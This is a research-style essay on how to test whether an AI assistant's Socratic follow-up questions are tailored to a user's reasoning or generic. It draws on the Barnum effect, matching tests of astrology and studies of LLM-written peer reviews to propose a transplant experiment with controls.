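# Testing whether an AI assistant's follow-up questions are tailored or templated

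## What makes a follow-up question tailored, and why ratings alone do not show it

AI assistants built on large language models, such as ChatGPT, mostly answer questions, but they can also ask them. Tutoring systems ask questions so that students work out the answer instead of copying it, and assistants meant to help people think through an argument or a decision do so for much the same reason. Teachers call this approach Socratic, and it depends on the questioner having understood what the other person said. But a language model can also produce questions that sound probing and would suit almost anyone. Users who see only their own conversation have little evidence for telling these generic questions from tailored ones.

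A follow-up question is tailored if its content depends on what this user said or how this user reasoned, and templated if it comes from a stock form that the assistant uses whatever the user has said. One way to test this is a transplant, in which a researcher moves the question, unchanged, into another conversation and sees whether judges notice. Researchers can also compare the questions one assistant asks across unrelated conversations, or alter one step of the user's reasoning and see whether the question changes. Nobody appears to have published a full transplant test of an assistant's Socratic questions, so much of the evidence comes from similar tests in other fields, some of them far from AI.

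An invented example will serve throughout. A user argues that a new cycle lane made a street safer, because accidents fell from 12 to 7 the next year. The assistant might reply with any of these:

- "Did accidents also fall on streets without a lane?"
- "What assumptions are you making?"
- "You said accidents fell after the lane opened; what assumptions are you making?"

The question about other streets is tailored because it addresses the weak point of this particular argument. If accidents fell all over town that year, perhaps because of mild weather, the lane may have had no effect. The bare question about assumptions is templated. The version that opens with "You said" is surface tailoring, because it adds the user's words to the same stock question without changing its meaning.

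### What a question can fit

A follow-up question can be tailored to the topic of the conversation, the user's task, a claim the user has made, or a step in the user's reasoning.

"How do cycle lanes affect local shops?" fits the topic, so an assistant could ask it of anyone discussing cycle lanes. "How would you measure whether the street is safer?" fits the task of judging a road-safety scheme, so an assistant could ask it before the user had argued anything. "Where do the figures 12 and 7 come from?" fits a claim the user made. The question about streets without a lane fits a step in the user's reasoning, from "accidents fell" to "the lane did it". A question's anchor is the claim or step it is about. If the user kept the figures but said only that accidents fell and they wanted to know why, the question about the figures would still apply. The question about other streets would become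 a suggestion for finding out why, since there would be no conclusion to challenge.

Existing tutoring systems ask questions that are tailored to different degrees, not always by design. Gold and Geng (2024), in *On the Helpfulness of a Zero-Shot Socratic Tutor*, put a tutor based on the language model GPT-4 into an introductory data science course with 127 students. They gave the model the homework and the solutions, and told it to answer each query with a single question. A student stuck on question 4c might get "Are you familiar with how logical operators work in Python?", which fits the task and would suit anyone stuck on that problem. The student might also get "What part are you having trouble with?", which assumes only that the student is stuck.

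*Reasoning Trajectories for Socratic Debugging of Student Code* (2025) describes a method that starts from a chain of inferences that should lead a student from a misconception about their code to a contradiction, then generates one tutor question for each inference. For example, to help the student infer that the Python expression range(1) must have produced the value 0, the tutor should ask "Where did the value 0 come from?" Each question closely fits a line of reasoning that the system laid out in advance, but the student may not be following that line.

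A question can also be about reasoning without being about the *user's* reasoning. *KnowSim* (2026), which evaluates assistants on simulated users, prompts its Socratic assistant to ask about a "reasoning move" and forbids questions whose answers the user could look up. "What assumptions are you making?" would satisfy those rules in every conversation.

### Portable, templated, useful

People call a question generic for several reasons, and the reasons come apart.

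One sign that a question is templated is that it is portable, meaning that judges accept it in another conversation (the host) about as readily as in the one where the assistant asked it (the source). The closest published definition comes from research on online shopping systems that read a product description and ask about missing information. Zhang and Zhu (2021), in *Diverse and Specific Clarification Question Generation with Keywords*, define a question's specificity by "the size of its applicable range", so a question that applies to only one product is more specific than one that applies to all of them. They removed questions like "Does it ship to Canada?" from their training data as too universal.

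A single question can't show whether it came from a template, because that depends on the assistant's habits. An assistant might compose "What would change your mind?" without a template and never use it again, yet the question would still fit many other conversations. Conversely, "You said accidents fell after the lane opened; what assumptions are you making?" comes from a template, but it would make no sense in a conversation about choosing a university, and judges would presumably reject it there.

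Some systems use templates on purpose. *Reflecting in the Reflection* (2026) describes a pair of language-model agents that develop reflection questions for students. One agent drafts the questions, and the other coaches it by asking Socratic questions, using a set of canonical question stems supplied in its prompt. The coach also reads the draft, so it may combine a stock stem with content that only makes sense for that draft. A familiar stem is therefore weak evidence that a question is not tailored. Stronger evidence would be the same stem appearing with the same content whatever the draft.

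Usefulness is also separate from tailoring. Rao and Daumé III (2019), in *Answer-based Adversarial Training for Generating Clarification Questions*, give "What are the dimensions?" as their example of a highly generic question about home appliances, yet a person buying a fridge badly needs the answer. They had raters score specificity and usefulness on separate scales. Their usefulness scale gives 3 out of 4 to a question that would help a large number of buyers, and 1 to a question that would help only the person asking. That suits a seller deciding what to put in a product description, but when an assistant is helping one person think, there is no reason to score a question lower because nobody else would need it. A tailored question can also be useless, such as "Why 12 and 7, and not 13 and 8?", which could hardly belong to another conversation but doesn't help the user.

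Seeming useful is also different from being useful. An independent coder in Gold and Geng's study judged 71% of the tutor's exchanges before the first midterm exam to be very helpful, and students who had used the tutor rated it 4.0 out of 5 on average. The exam results showed no clear gain. After an adjustment for programming background, light users scored about 6 points out of 100 lower than non-users, and heavy users about 13 points lower. Gold and Geng distrust that estimate, with good reason, because students chose their own sources of help and the same method made the textbook look harmful. The study therefore shows that a tutor can get favourable ratings without clear evidence that it helps or harms students' results.

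### Asking raters whether a question is specific

The obvious way to find out whether a question is tailored is to show people the conversation and ask them. Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) did this for all kinds of chatbot replies in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*. They were presenting Meena, a chatbot Google had trained on social media conversations, and wanted a quality measure that bland replies could not satisfy.

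To apply their label, a crowd worker first decides whether a reply makes sense in context. If it does, the worker then decides whether it is specific to that context. A reply that doesn't make sense automatically counts as not specific. If someone says "I love tennis" and the chatbot answers "That's nice", the reply is sensible but not specific, since it "could be used in dozens of different contexts". A reply about never getting enough of Roger Federer is specific.

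To show why the second step, rating specificity, was needed, Adiwardana and colleagues built GenericBot, which answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Workers judged 70% of its replies sensible, compared with 62% for DialoGPT, a real conversational model of the time. On specificity, GenericBot scored zero and DialoGPT 39%. So the specificity label works on an extreme case, and a two-line program can pass most of the time if raters are asked only whether a follow-up question makes sense.

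The trouble starts with replies that are less extreme. Five workers labelled each of 1,477 context-and-reply pairs, and on specificity they agreed 66% of the time, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.30. Krippendorff's alpha is a measure of agreement that corrects for luck:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement that random labelling would produce. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The workers agreed 66% of the time, so D_o is 0.34. With an alpha of 0.30, D_e is about 0.49 (0.34 divided by 0.70), which means random labelling would have produced about 51% agreement. The workers agreed somewhat more on whether a reply made sense, with 76% agreement and an alpha of 0.42.

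Raters of shopping questions had similar difficulty. Zhang and Zhu's annotators rated each question's specificity on a scale from "this product only" to "any product in the category". Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.546 for specificity, the lowest of five criteria, compared with 0.933 for grammar. Agreement can be even lower for usefulness, for which *Ask what's missing and what's useful* (2021) reports an alpha of 0.0948, barely above chance.

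Poor agreement comes partly from loose definitions, and tighter ones help a lot. In *HelpCoach* (2026), a study of how students ask a chatbot for help, two authors coded 739 student questions for whether each named a particular piece of course knowledge and a particular kind of help. After four rounds of settling their differences, they agreed on 98% of the knowledge labels and 89% of the labels for kind of help. This is much better agreement than Meena's crowd workers reached, but the job was also easier because the homework tasks were known and there was a fixed list of things a question could be about. The labels also covered only fit to the task, and a coding scheme for fit to one user's reasoning would need a new list for every user.

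Adiwardana and colleagues considered the agreement between their raters reasonable because they only reported averages over many replies. Averaging cancels out random disagreement, but it doesn't correct a mistake that most raters make in the same direction. There is reason to expect such a mistake in specificity labels, because to judge that "That's nice" could be used in dozens of contexts, a worker has to imagine those contexts while seeing only the one conversation where the reply already fits.

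### Forer's personality sketch

Bertram Forer's *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949) reported an early example of this problem, a demonstration on the 39 students in his introductory psychology class. He gave them a personality questionnaire and a week later handed each of them a typed sketch with the student's name on it. All the sketches contained the same 13 statements, taken largely from a newsstand astrology book. One was "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself". Forer asked the students to rate, from 0 to 5, how well the sketch revealed the basic characteristics of their personality. Sixteen gave it a 5 and eighteen gave it a 4. They rated the questionnaire even higher, with only one student giving it less than a 4. Forer then read out the first statement and asked who had something similar on their sheet, and all the students raised their hands.

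Of the 39 students, 38 accepted the statement about being self-critical, and presumably it was true of them. Forer objected to treating such agreement as evidence that the test or the tester had found out anything about a particular reader, since almost anyone would agree with a statement that is true of nearly everyone.

Later psychologists named this the Barnum effect, after the circus owner P. T. Barnum. Dickson and Kelly (1985), in *The 'Barnum Effect' in Personality Assessment*, reviewed some 35 years of research on it. They argue that people accept such statements because the statements do fit and there is nothing else to compare them with, not simply because people are gullible. They also describe a 1972 experiment by Snyder and Larson, in which people who believed that a general sketch had been written for them rated it as more accurate than people who took it to be generally true.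 Several later studies found the same. An assistant's question always comes with a similar suggestion that it was written for the user, because it arrives as a reply to the user's own message.

However, Greene found in 1977 that people can tell that a general sketch isn't unique to them if researchers ask outright. His students called the sketch accurate but recognised that it would suit their classmates equally well. Harris and Greene got a similar result in 1984 with real personality feedback for comparison. Dickson and Kelly conclude that people can separate accuracy from uniqueness when asked, but that it is unclear whether they do so otherwise. This supports the second step of Meena's label, which does ask, but it is a reason not to rely on users' spontaneous sense that an assistant "really got" their argument.

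That spontaneous sense is easy to find among users of language models today. *Divination by Prompt* (2026) looked at Chinese social media posts about fortune-telling with the model DeepSeek, where many users call the readings highly, even "scarily", accurate. It attributes this largely to the Barnum effect and confirmation bias, and adds that people are more likely to post about a striking hit than a dull miss. *Understanding Fortunetelling with Large Language Models in China* (2026), an interview study, gives the same explanation. But seventeen of its participants also noticed the model adjusting its answers to their tone and expectations, and most accepted this. Some of what felt personal may therefore have been a response to the user, at least to their mood, but users' reports of how a reading felt cannot show how much.

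Forer's students are an imperfect parallel for people who rate follow-up questions. The students judged flattering or at least interesting claims about themselves, while a hired rater judges a question put to a stranger, so vanity is not a factor. But the same comparison is missing in both cases, and a change of method can supply it.

### Picking the right one out of several

Forer briefly mentioned a remedy, the matching test. A judge sees several descriptions and has to pick out the one that belongs to a particular person, rather than say whether a single description fits. A description that suits everyone gives the judge no reason to match it to this person rather than another. Forer noted that when researchers used matching procedures, the results supported trained clinicians' readings of some personality tests fairly well, but did not support the claims of certain handwriting analysts.

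The best-known example is Carlson's test of astrology, which *Double-Blind Test of Astrology* (1983) describes in full and *Nature* published as *A double-blind test of astrology* (1985). Astrologers wrote personality descriptions from volunteers' birth charts. Each volunteer then chose the best fit from three descriptions, their own and two written for other people. Guessing would be right one time in three, and the astrologers who advised on the design predicted that volunteers would be right at least half the time. Of 83 volunteers, 28 (34%) chose their own.

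Carlson checked the guessing rate against a control group, since people might choose a description because it was more flattering than the others. The control group saw the same sets of three descriptions, none of them written about the person choosing. Of these 94 people, 42 (45%) chose the "correct" one, a higher rate than among the people the descriptions were about. Carlson put this down to a statistical fluctuation, as it fell just short of the threshold he had set beforehand. The result is still a useful warning that judges can favour an item for reasons unrelated to whose it is.

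In the second half of the experiment, the astrologers did the matching. Each received a birth chart and three profiles from a standard personality questionnaire, one of them from the person whose chart it was. They chose correctly in 40 of 116 cases, again 34%. They also rated how well each profile fitted the chart on a scale from 1 to 10. Ratings for first choices clustered around 8, so the astrologers generally felt they had found a good fit, but profiles with high ratings were no more likely to be correct than those with low ratings. A later reanalysis disputed Carlson's statistics and found that the astrologers did marginally better than chance (p = 0.054). That result is too weak to establish astrology but, according to the reanalysis, strong enough to make Carlson's flat verdict against it untenable.

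Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy in other matching tests. McGrew and McFall (1990), in *A Scientific Inquiry Into the Validity of Astrology*, had six expert astrologers match 23 birth charts to case files that included life histories and photographs. The experts did no better than chance or a control subject who was not an astrologer, no matter how sure they were of a match. In 2024 the website Clearer Thinking gave 152 astrologers a 12-question matching test on which random guessing would average 2.4 correct answers. Most expected to do far better. According to IFLScience's *Astrologists Are Overly Confident and Terrible at Astrology, Study Finds*, those who considered themselves world-class experts averaged 2.2.

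A failed match can mean that the descriptions were not tailored or that the judges could not recognise a correct one. Carlson's volunteers failed to pick out the astrologers' descriptions of them, but they also could not reliably pick their own questionnaire profile from a set of three (25 of 56, no better than a control group). People may be unable to recognise a correct description of themselves in that form at all, in which case their failure with the astrologers' descriptions would not be evidence about astrology. Carlson therefore drew no conclusion from that half of the experiment. A matching test needs at least one kind of pairing that judges can recognise.

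*Science versus the stars* (2008) gave 52 college students a true and a bogus summary of their results on an established personality test, and a true and a bogus astrological summary. The students picked out their real test results more often than chance would allow, but could not pick out their real astrological summary. Their accuracy ratings showed the Barnum effect for both kinds of summary. Although the same students did both tasks, only their attempts to pick out the real summaries distinguished the informative personality test from the uninformative astrology.

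For a follow-up question, the wrong pairing is with another user's conversation. If nine judges in ten say that "What assumptions are you making?" fits the conversation about the cycle lane, and nine in ten say the same of "Did accidents also fall on streets without a lane?", the two questions have identical ratings. But if both were put to a user weighing up two job offers, most judges would presumably still accept the question about assumptions and reject the one about accidents. The questions differ in how much acceptance drops between the right conversation and a wrong one, which ratings collected only in the right conversation can't measure. The size of the drop will depend a good deal on which wrong conversation the researcher picks.

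## Choosing the conversations between which a question is moved

As of December 2026, there seems to be no published transplant test of Socratic questions, and existing collections of such questions rely on direct ratings. Raters scored one large set, described in *Discerning minds or generic tutors?* (2025), for fluency, relevance and answerability. *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation* (Calvo Figueras and Agerri, 2025) came closer to a transplant test. Its annotators, journalists and fact-checkers, judged nearly 5,000 questions about 220 argumentative texts and could reject a question because it "could be applied to any text". But like Meena's raters, they saw each question only in its own context and had to imagine other contexts.

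Anyone who wants to run a transplant therefore has to assemble it from parts that other fields have tried.

### Sampling conversations and extracting questions

The researcher first samples source conversations at random, at points where the user has already offered some reasoning. Choosing conversations for their good questions would determine the result in advance. All the conversations should also come from an assistant working under the same instructions, because instructions can make questions alike. For example, in 2023 the machine-learning conference ICLR gave peer reviewers a separate box for comments on clarity, quality, novelty and reproducibility. *Twice-Told Critiques* (Gusev, 2026) measured how often reviewers of the same paper raised the same problems, and found that deleting the box's contents lowered the overlap from 10.8% to 9.7%. An assistant told to "probe assumptions"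 would probably show a similar effect.

The next step is to extract the question, which is difficult because assistants seldom send a question alone. A typical turn might read, "That's a striking drop! Would it have happened anyway?" If the researcher keeps the opening remark, judges may spot the move from it even when the question is generic, but without the remark, the "it" in the question may no longer refer to anything.

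Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026) met this difficulty in *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, where they used a language model to split peer reviews into separate comments. They told the model to make each comment understandable on its own, for example by replacing "this issue" with the issue itself. That works well for comparing comments, but rewriting a follow-up question this way before moving it to another conversation could make a templated question look tailored. "Would it have happened anyway?" could follow almost any claim about cause and effect, but if it is rewritten as "Would the fall in accidents have happened anyway?", it fits only a conversation about accidents. It is safer to keep the assistant's wording, drop the opening remark, and exclude questions that make no sense without that remark. If a turn contains several questions, a fixed rule, such as always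 taking the last one, prevents the researcher from choosing whichever they prefer.

### Far hosts and near hosts

The researcher then chooses hosts with increasing similarity to the source, from conversations that share nothing with it to ones that share nearly everything except the step in the reasoning that the question is about. For the cycle-lane questions, the table gives one possible host at each level of similarity, with the verdicts that attentive judges would presumably reach.

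| Host | What the user in the host says | Tailored: "Did accidents also fall on streets without a lane?" | Templated: "What assumptions are you making?" | Surface-tailored: "You said accidents fell after the lane opened; what assumptions are you making?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated topic | "I should take the job that pays more." | Doesn't fit | Fits | Doesn't fit |
| Same topic, different user | "Cycle lanes hurt shops because customers can't park." | Doesn't fit | Fits | Doesn't fit |
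| Same problem, different error | "Accidents fell from 12 to 7 after the lane opened, which is a 58% fall." | Misses the point | Fits | Fits |
| Same conclusion, different reasoning | "Accidents fell after the lane opened, but one year proves little. The street is safer because a kerb now separates bikes from lorries." | Misses the point | Fits | Fits |

If a question doesn't fit a conversation on an unrelated topic, that shows only that the question contains something from its source. The tailored and surface-tailored questions both fail to fit, so this comparison doesn't distinguish them. A judge who notices the word "lane" in a conversation about jobs can reject either question without understanding anyone's argument. Unrelated conversations are therefore too easy a test, but they still help catch the most portable questions, which fit the conversation about jobs as well as their own.

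Developers of dialogue systems have faced the same problem when training a system to pick the right reply from a list. They need wrong replies, and an easy way to get them is to draw replies at random from other conversations. *Challenging Instances are Worth Learning* (2021) proposed a harder set, in which a model generates wrong replies that share keywords with the conversation, so that a system relying on shared words will make mistakes. *Pneg* (2022), which presents another method for generating wrong replies, suggests that replies resembling the conversation may push systems to learn more than surface similarity. One training set in *A Systematic Evaluation of Response Selection for Open Domain Dialogue* (2022) took half of its wrong replies from elsewhere in the same dialogue. A transplant could do the same by moving a question to an earlier or later point in its own conversation, where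 the user and the topic stay the same.

If a question doesn't fit a host conversation on the same topic with a different user, it depends on more than the topic. "How do cycle lanes affect local shops?" would fit the conversation with the user who is worried about parking, so it is about cycle lanes in general. The question about streets without a lane doesn't fit there, but neither does the surface-tailored question, because this user never said that accidents fell.

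The surface-tailored question stops failing when the host shares the problem, because its opening is true of the new user and the rest suits anyone. The question about other streets still fails because it doesn't address this user's mistake. The user took 7 as a percentage of 12 (the real fall is 42%) and needs a question about that calculation. A failure here shows that the question is tailored to a particular error and not just to the problem.

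The nearest published parallel for this rung is *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026), which tests how faithfully language models can play students with a given misconception. For each maths problem, a model writes teacher feedback for the student's actual misconception and for a different one, using the same prompt with only the description of the misconception changed. The third piece of feedback is always "That's not the right answer. Can you try again?" The study gives the feedback to simulated students, not judges, but judges could make the same three-way comparison.

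When the host shares the conclusion but not the reasoning, both users believe the lane made the street safer and mention the fall in accidents, but the user in the host gives the kerb as the reason. A judge can't reject the question about other streets because of a stray word or an unknown fact, so a rejection is the best evidence from a transplant that the question depends on how the first user reasoned.

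The ladder doesn't measure distance on a single scale, because a question can fail on one near rung and pass on the other. "Has the traffic moved to neighbouring streets?" challenges the claim that the street is safer because of the lane, however the user reached that conclusion. It would fit the user with the kerb but not the user with the wrong percentage. This pattern helps locate the question's anchor, here the conclusion.

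The main drawback of near hosts is that the moved question may be reasonable to ask there too. In *Pneg*, human annotators checked replies that were meant to be wrong and found that the paper's method produced the most replies that were wrong but hard to reject. It also produced slightly more replies that weren't wrong at all than the automatic method used for comparison. In a transplant, the researcher can guard against this by writing down each question's anchor beforehand and checking that the host lacks it. Otherwise, when judges accept a moved question, the question may be generic, or the two users may have reasoned alike, since a tailored question should also fit another person who made the same mistake.

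Near hosts are also hard to find. *Misconception Diagnosis From Student-Tutor Dialogue* (2026) collected 922 conversations from an online learning platform, in which tutors identified 546 different misconceptions, most of them only once. Among students who attempted the same exercise, it is easy to find two with different errors but hard to find two with the same error. Outside schoolwork, two users seldom discuss the same problem, so researchers would probably have to recruit people and give them a set problem to argue about.

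### Matching and repair

A good opening question can seem out of place ten turns into a conversation, when the user has already answered it. The researcher therefore matches the source and host conversations on turn position, length so far and the length of the user's last message. Both conversations should stop just before the assistant's question, because the user's real reply would reveal what the assistant had asked.

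Swapping questions between two conversations also helps, because each question then appears once in its original conversation and once in the other. An unusually appealing question gains equally in both, which guards against the kind of irrelevant preference that Carlson's control group showed.

Some questions will still give themselves away, and the researcher has to repair or exclude them. Each repair has a cost:

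- **Names.** Cutting "Priya" from "Priya, did accidents also fall elsewhere?" costs nothing. Changing "Station Road" to "the street" costs little, unless the question turns on something particular to Station Road, such as a long closure for roadworks.
- **Pronouns.** Changing "she" to "they" is usually harmless. But if "she" is the engineer whose accident count the user relied on, and the host mentions no such person, the question has lost its anchor and no change of pronoun will restore it.
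- **Formatting.** The researcher can standardise spelling, emoji and bullet points throughout. This rarely changes what a question asks, though a question about "the second row" needs its table.

If topic words reveal that a question has been moved, it is better to choose a conversation on a closer topic, where those words belong, than to delete them. Deleting them is the most damaging fix because it can make a tailored question look templated. Without "accidents", "streets" and "lane", the tailored question becomes something like "Did it also happen elsewhere?", which would suit many arguments about cause and effect. The test would then show that the question fits other conversations, but only because the researcher had edited it.

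Excluding questions also biases the results. The most detailed questions are the most likely to be recognizable as coming from another conversation, so dropping them leaves the blander ones and makes the assistant look more templated than it is. Keeping them has the opposite effect. A sensible compromise is to apply every repair to the question in both its source conversation and the host, report how many questions were excluded, and give the results with and without the repaired ones.

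### GPT-4's comments on the wrong papers

The closest published experiment to a transplant concerns comments on scientific papers. In *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 review 3,096 papers from 15 *Nature* family journals and 1,709 ICLR submissions, then asked whether its feedback was generic and would apply to many papers.

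They began by measuring how far GPT-4 agreed with human reviewers of the same paper. GPT-4 itself did the comparing. It listed the criticisms in each review, paired those that made the same point and rated how closely each pair matched, and the researchers discarded the weaker matches. They checked the pairing against human judgments, and it scored 82.4% on F1, a measure that penalises both missed and false matches. Their main measure of overlap was the hit rate:

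$$\text{hit rate} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A|}$$

Here A is the set of GPT-4's comments on a paper and B is the set of one human reviewer's comments, so the hit rate is the share of GPT-4's comments that the reviewer also made. It averaged 30.85% for the *Nature* journals and 39.23% for ICLR. Two human reviewers of the same paper overlapped about as much, at 28.58% for the *Nature* journals and 35.25% for ICLR.

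Liang and colleagues then shuffled the reviews, comparing GPT-4's comments on one paper with a human review of a different paper. For the *Nature* journals, the other paper came from the same journal and the same broad category, such as health sciences. For ICLR, it was a random paper from the same year. Under the null hypothesis that GPT-4 mostly produces generic feedback, its comments should match reviews of the wrong paper almost as often as reviews of the right one. After the shuffle, the overlap fell from 30.85% to 0.43% for the *Nature* journals and from 39.23% to 3.91% for ICLR.

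These drops are easily large enough to reject the null hypothesis, so GPT-4's comments clearly depended on which paper it had read. But they don't show that the comments engaged deeply with the papers, partly because the host papers were fairly different from the originals. Two health-science papers in one journal may have little in common beyond the discipline. If GPT-4 advised one research team to test their method on more X-ray datasets, that would be stock advice with the paper's subject inserted, yet it might well match nothing in a review of a paper about blood samples. Surface tailoring could therefore have produced much of the drop.

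The measure also records agreement with a human reviewer, which is different from fit. About 42% of GPT-4's comments on the *Nature* papers, and 23% of those on the ICLR papers, matched no comment from a human reviewer of the same paper. These comments already scored zero before the shuffle, so a drop in score can't show whether they were generic. They would include any remark that applies to every paper but that human reviewers don't bother to make. There may have been many such remarks, because GPT-4 commented on the implications of the research about seven times as often as human reviewers did.

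Liang and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave certain advice more often than human reviewers did, and was 2.19 times as likely to ask for experiments on more datasets. The human reviewers were 6.71 times as likely as GPT-4 to ask for ablation experiments, which remove part of a method to see what it contributes. In a separate survey of 308 researchers who had received GPT-4's comments on their own papers, 57.4% found the comments helpful or very helpful, but some complained that they were vague or lacked in-depth criticism of the method. Recurring advice may also explain why more overlap remained after the shuffle at ICLR, where all the papers belong to one field and prompt similar requests.

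### Stock criticism from newer models

A similar comparison with a newer model gives an even lower figure. Gusev used GPT-6 Luna to extract and group criticisms from reviews by humans and models. In a validation sample, reviews of the same paper overlapped by 11.1% and reviews of different papers by 0.4%. In a larger set of ICLR reviews, reviews of different papers overlapped by 0.2% in 2026 and 0.1% in 2027. Taken alone, these figures would suggest that reviewers almost never reuse a criticism for different papers.

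In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) found that AI reviewers reused phrases across papers more than human reviewers did. They had reviewing agents based on GPT-5.1 and Claude review 60 ICLR papers from a wide range of research areas. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers, and "if not, can you comment on" in GPT-5.1's reviews of 13.3%. The most common phrases in human reviews appeared in fewer than 1%. The researchers also represented each review's content and style numerically and measured how similar the reviews of different papers were. Average similarity was 0.470 for human reviewers, 0.553 for Claude and 0.646 for GPT-5.1.

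The two results are compatible because they measure different things. Gusev's model grouped two criticisms only if they identified the same problem in the same element of a paper, which comments on different papers can hardly do. That rule suited Gusev, who wanted to check that the model wasn't lumping unrelated criticisms together. But under it, "How does the method handle missing data?" and "How does the method handle noisy labels?" would not count as a repeat. Moving comments to distant papers can therefore miss a formula that someone reading fifty reviews would notice. However, a shared opening doesn't prove that a question is templated, since missing data might be the right thing to ask about.

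Fichtl and colleagues searched reviews of 50 ICLR papers for more complete stock criticisms, such as requests for a more comprehensive analysis or for tests of "hyperparameter sensitivity" (how much the results depend on a method's settings). Depending on the phrase, such criticisms appeared in reviews of 9 to 37 papers by Llama 4 Scout, 2 to 24 by Qwen3 and 0 to 8 by GPT-5, all models from 2025, so how templated the comments are evidently depends heavily on the model. No phrase appeared in more than 14 of the 192 human reviews (7%), compared with up to 8 of 50 (16%) for GPT-5, but GPT-5's reviews were more than seven times as long and had more room for stock phrases.

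Human reviewers also have favourite themes. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) sorted criticisms into 14 groups and found that language models complained especially often about weak comparisons with existing methods, and humans about missing analysis of computing costs. A recurring theme is weaker evidence of a template than a recurring sentence, because many papers may have the same weakness.

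Agreement between models about a single paper is even weaker evidence. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports that two AI reviewers of the same paper made the same criticism of the same part 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two human reviewers. The AI reviewers may have shared a template, or they may have noticed the same real flaw. Trying the criticism on a paper without that flaw would help distinguish these explanations.

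### Control items

A transplant also needs control items, which are questions whose results the researcher can predict. The simplest are stock questions. "What assumptions are you making?" should fit the host conversations about as well as its source. If judges reject it in the hosts, they are detecting the move from something other than the question's content, perhaps a mismatch in length or tone.

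Calvo Figueras and Agerri provide less obvious stock questions. They generated some from templates by the argumentation theorist Douglas Walton and his colleagues, who matched standard questions to standard forms of argument. When someone relies on an expert's opinion, for example, one can ask whether other experts agree. Such a question should still fit when moved to another argument from expert opinion, but fit poorly when moved to other arguments. These controls matter because a question can fit a *form* of argument without being unique to one person's version of it. "Did accidents also fall on streets without a lane?" is a standard objection to before-and-after comparisons, and one could ask a version of it of anyone who credited a new speed limit with a fall in accidents.

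Researchers could also make controls by rewriting an assistant's tailored questions to be generic, which would keep length and style roughly constant. In *GOODPOINT*, Mun, Jung and colleagues (2026) did something similar with human reviewers' comments, using a model to worsen each comment in one respect, such as accuracy, tone or specificity. They then asked a model judge to identify what had changed. The judge was right more than 94% of the time for every kind of change except making a comment generic, where it was right only 62% of the time. Either many of the rewritten comments were still fairly specific or the judge often failed to recognize that they were generic, so people should check rewritten questions before using them as controls.

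Questions from human tutors serve as the opposite control. A tutor reads the source conversation up to the point where the assistant asked its question, then writes one of similar length. Judges should accept the tutors' questions in the source conversation and reject many of them in near hosts. If judges accept them everywhere, the hosts may be too similar or the judges too lenient, and the assistant's results can't be interpreted. If the tutors' questions pass this check, the drop in their acceptance can be compared with the assistant's.

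Human-written questions aren't always tailored, though. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul et al., 2025) describes a system that gave automated advice on ICLR 2025 reviews, aimed mainly at vague or generic comments. Of the 22,467 reviews selected, the system found nothing to improve in only 2,692 (12%). The other 88% were not all vague, since the system also looked for misunderstandings and rudeness, and it may have flagged comments that were fine. Still, experts reviewing in their own field evidently write many comments that could be more specific, and tutors may do the same. Each tutor should therefore note which claim or step the question is about. A second tutor can then read the conversation and the question without seeing that note, and the researcher can keep the question as a control if both tutors name the same claim or step.

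## Asking judges whether the question fits, and scoring their answers

After choosing the questions and hosts, the researcher has to decide what to ask the judges. They could rate how well a question fits a conversation, answer yes or no to "Was this question asked here?", choose which of two conversations a question came from, or choose which of two questions belongs to a conversation. These tasks are not interchangeable, and in each one something other than tailoring can influence the answer.

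### What sways judges in each format

Ratings give the most detail. On a scale from 1 to 7, a judge can show that "Did accidents also fall on streets without a lane?" is reasonable to ask the user who trusts the new kerb, but misses the point. The researcher then subtracts the question's average rating in the hosts from its average in the source. This removes the effect of how well the question is written, but not the effect of differences between the conversations. Almost any question seems appropriate after a message that ends "Have I missed anything?", so if such messages are more common in the hosts than in the sources, tailored questions will look portable. Some judges also rate more generously than others, so each judge should see as many questions in their sources as in hosts.

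"Was this question asked here?" has a right answer, so the researcher can score each judge. However, it encourages judges to look for clues that have nothing to do with whether the question fits. For example, a judge may say no because the question is more formal than the rest of the conversation. Judges may also lean towards yes or no whatever they are shown.

*Do We Notice when Communication Goes Awry?* (Galantucci and Roberts, 2014) shows how strong that leaning can be. Pairs of students discussed a cartoon by instant message for 15 minutes. Four times, for 30 seconds, the software connected them to members of another pair who were discussing a different cartoon. The students then had to say whether they had received messages meant for someone else, and won $3 if they were correct. After the researchers excluded one student for inconsistent answers, 11 of 19 said that they had, but so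 did 4 of 10 in a control group whose chats had never been crossed. When the topic was looser, 10 of 15 students with crossed chats said so, compared with 2 of 10 in the control group. Without the control groups, the researchers could not have separated noticing from general suspicion. In a transplant, the questions left in their source conversations serve as the control group. Telling judges that half of the questions have moved also helps, because they then don't have to guess how suspicious to be.

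If the judge instead has to choose between two conversations for one question, a tendency to answer yes or no no longer matters, and the question's quality is the same for both options. The choice can still depend on the conversations' receptiveness, meaning how readily judges accept any question there.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, ran a similar test on reward models, which developers use to score language models' replies to prompts. They scored each reply under its own prompt and under four random prompts. Depending on the reward model, 88% to 99% of replies scored highest under their own prompt, compared with 20% by chance. When they tried an all-purpose reply, "Thank you for your question. I will do my best to help," the original prompt came first only 19% to 21% of the time, which is what the test should show for a perfectly templated text.

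The all-purpose reply caused more trouble when the three wrong prompts were related to the original but asked for something else. Guessing would pick the original prompt 25% of the time, but two of the seven models picked it 43% and 47% of the time. The reply was always the same, so those models must have been reacting to the prompts themselves, perhaps because another language model had written the related ones. A researcher who writes or heavily edits the hosts but leaves the sources unchanged risks the same mistake.

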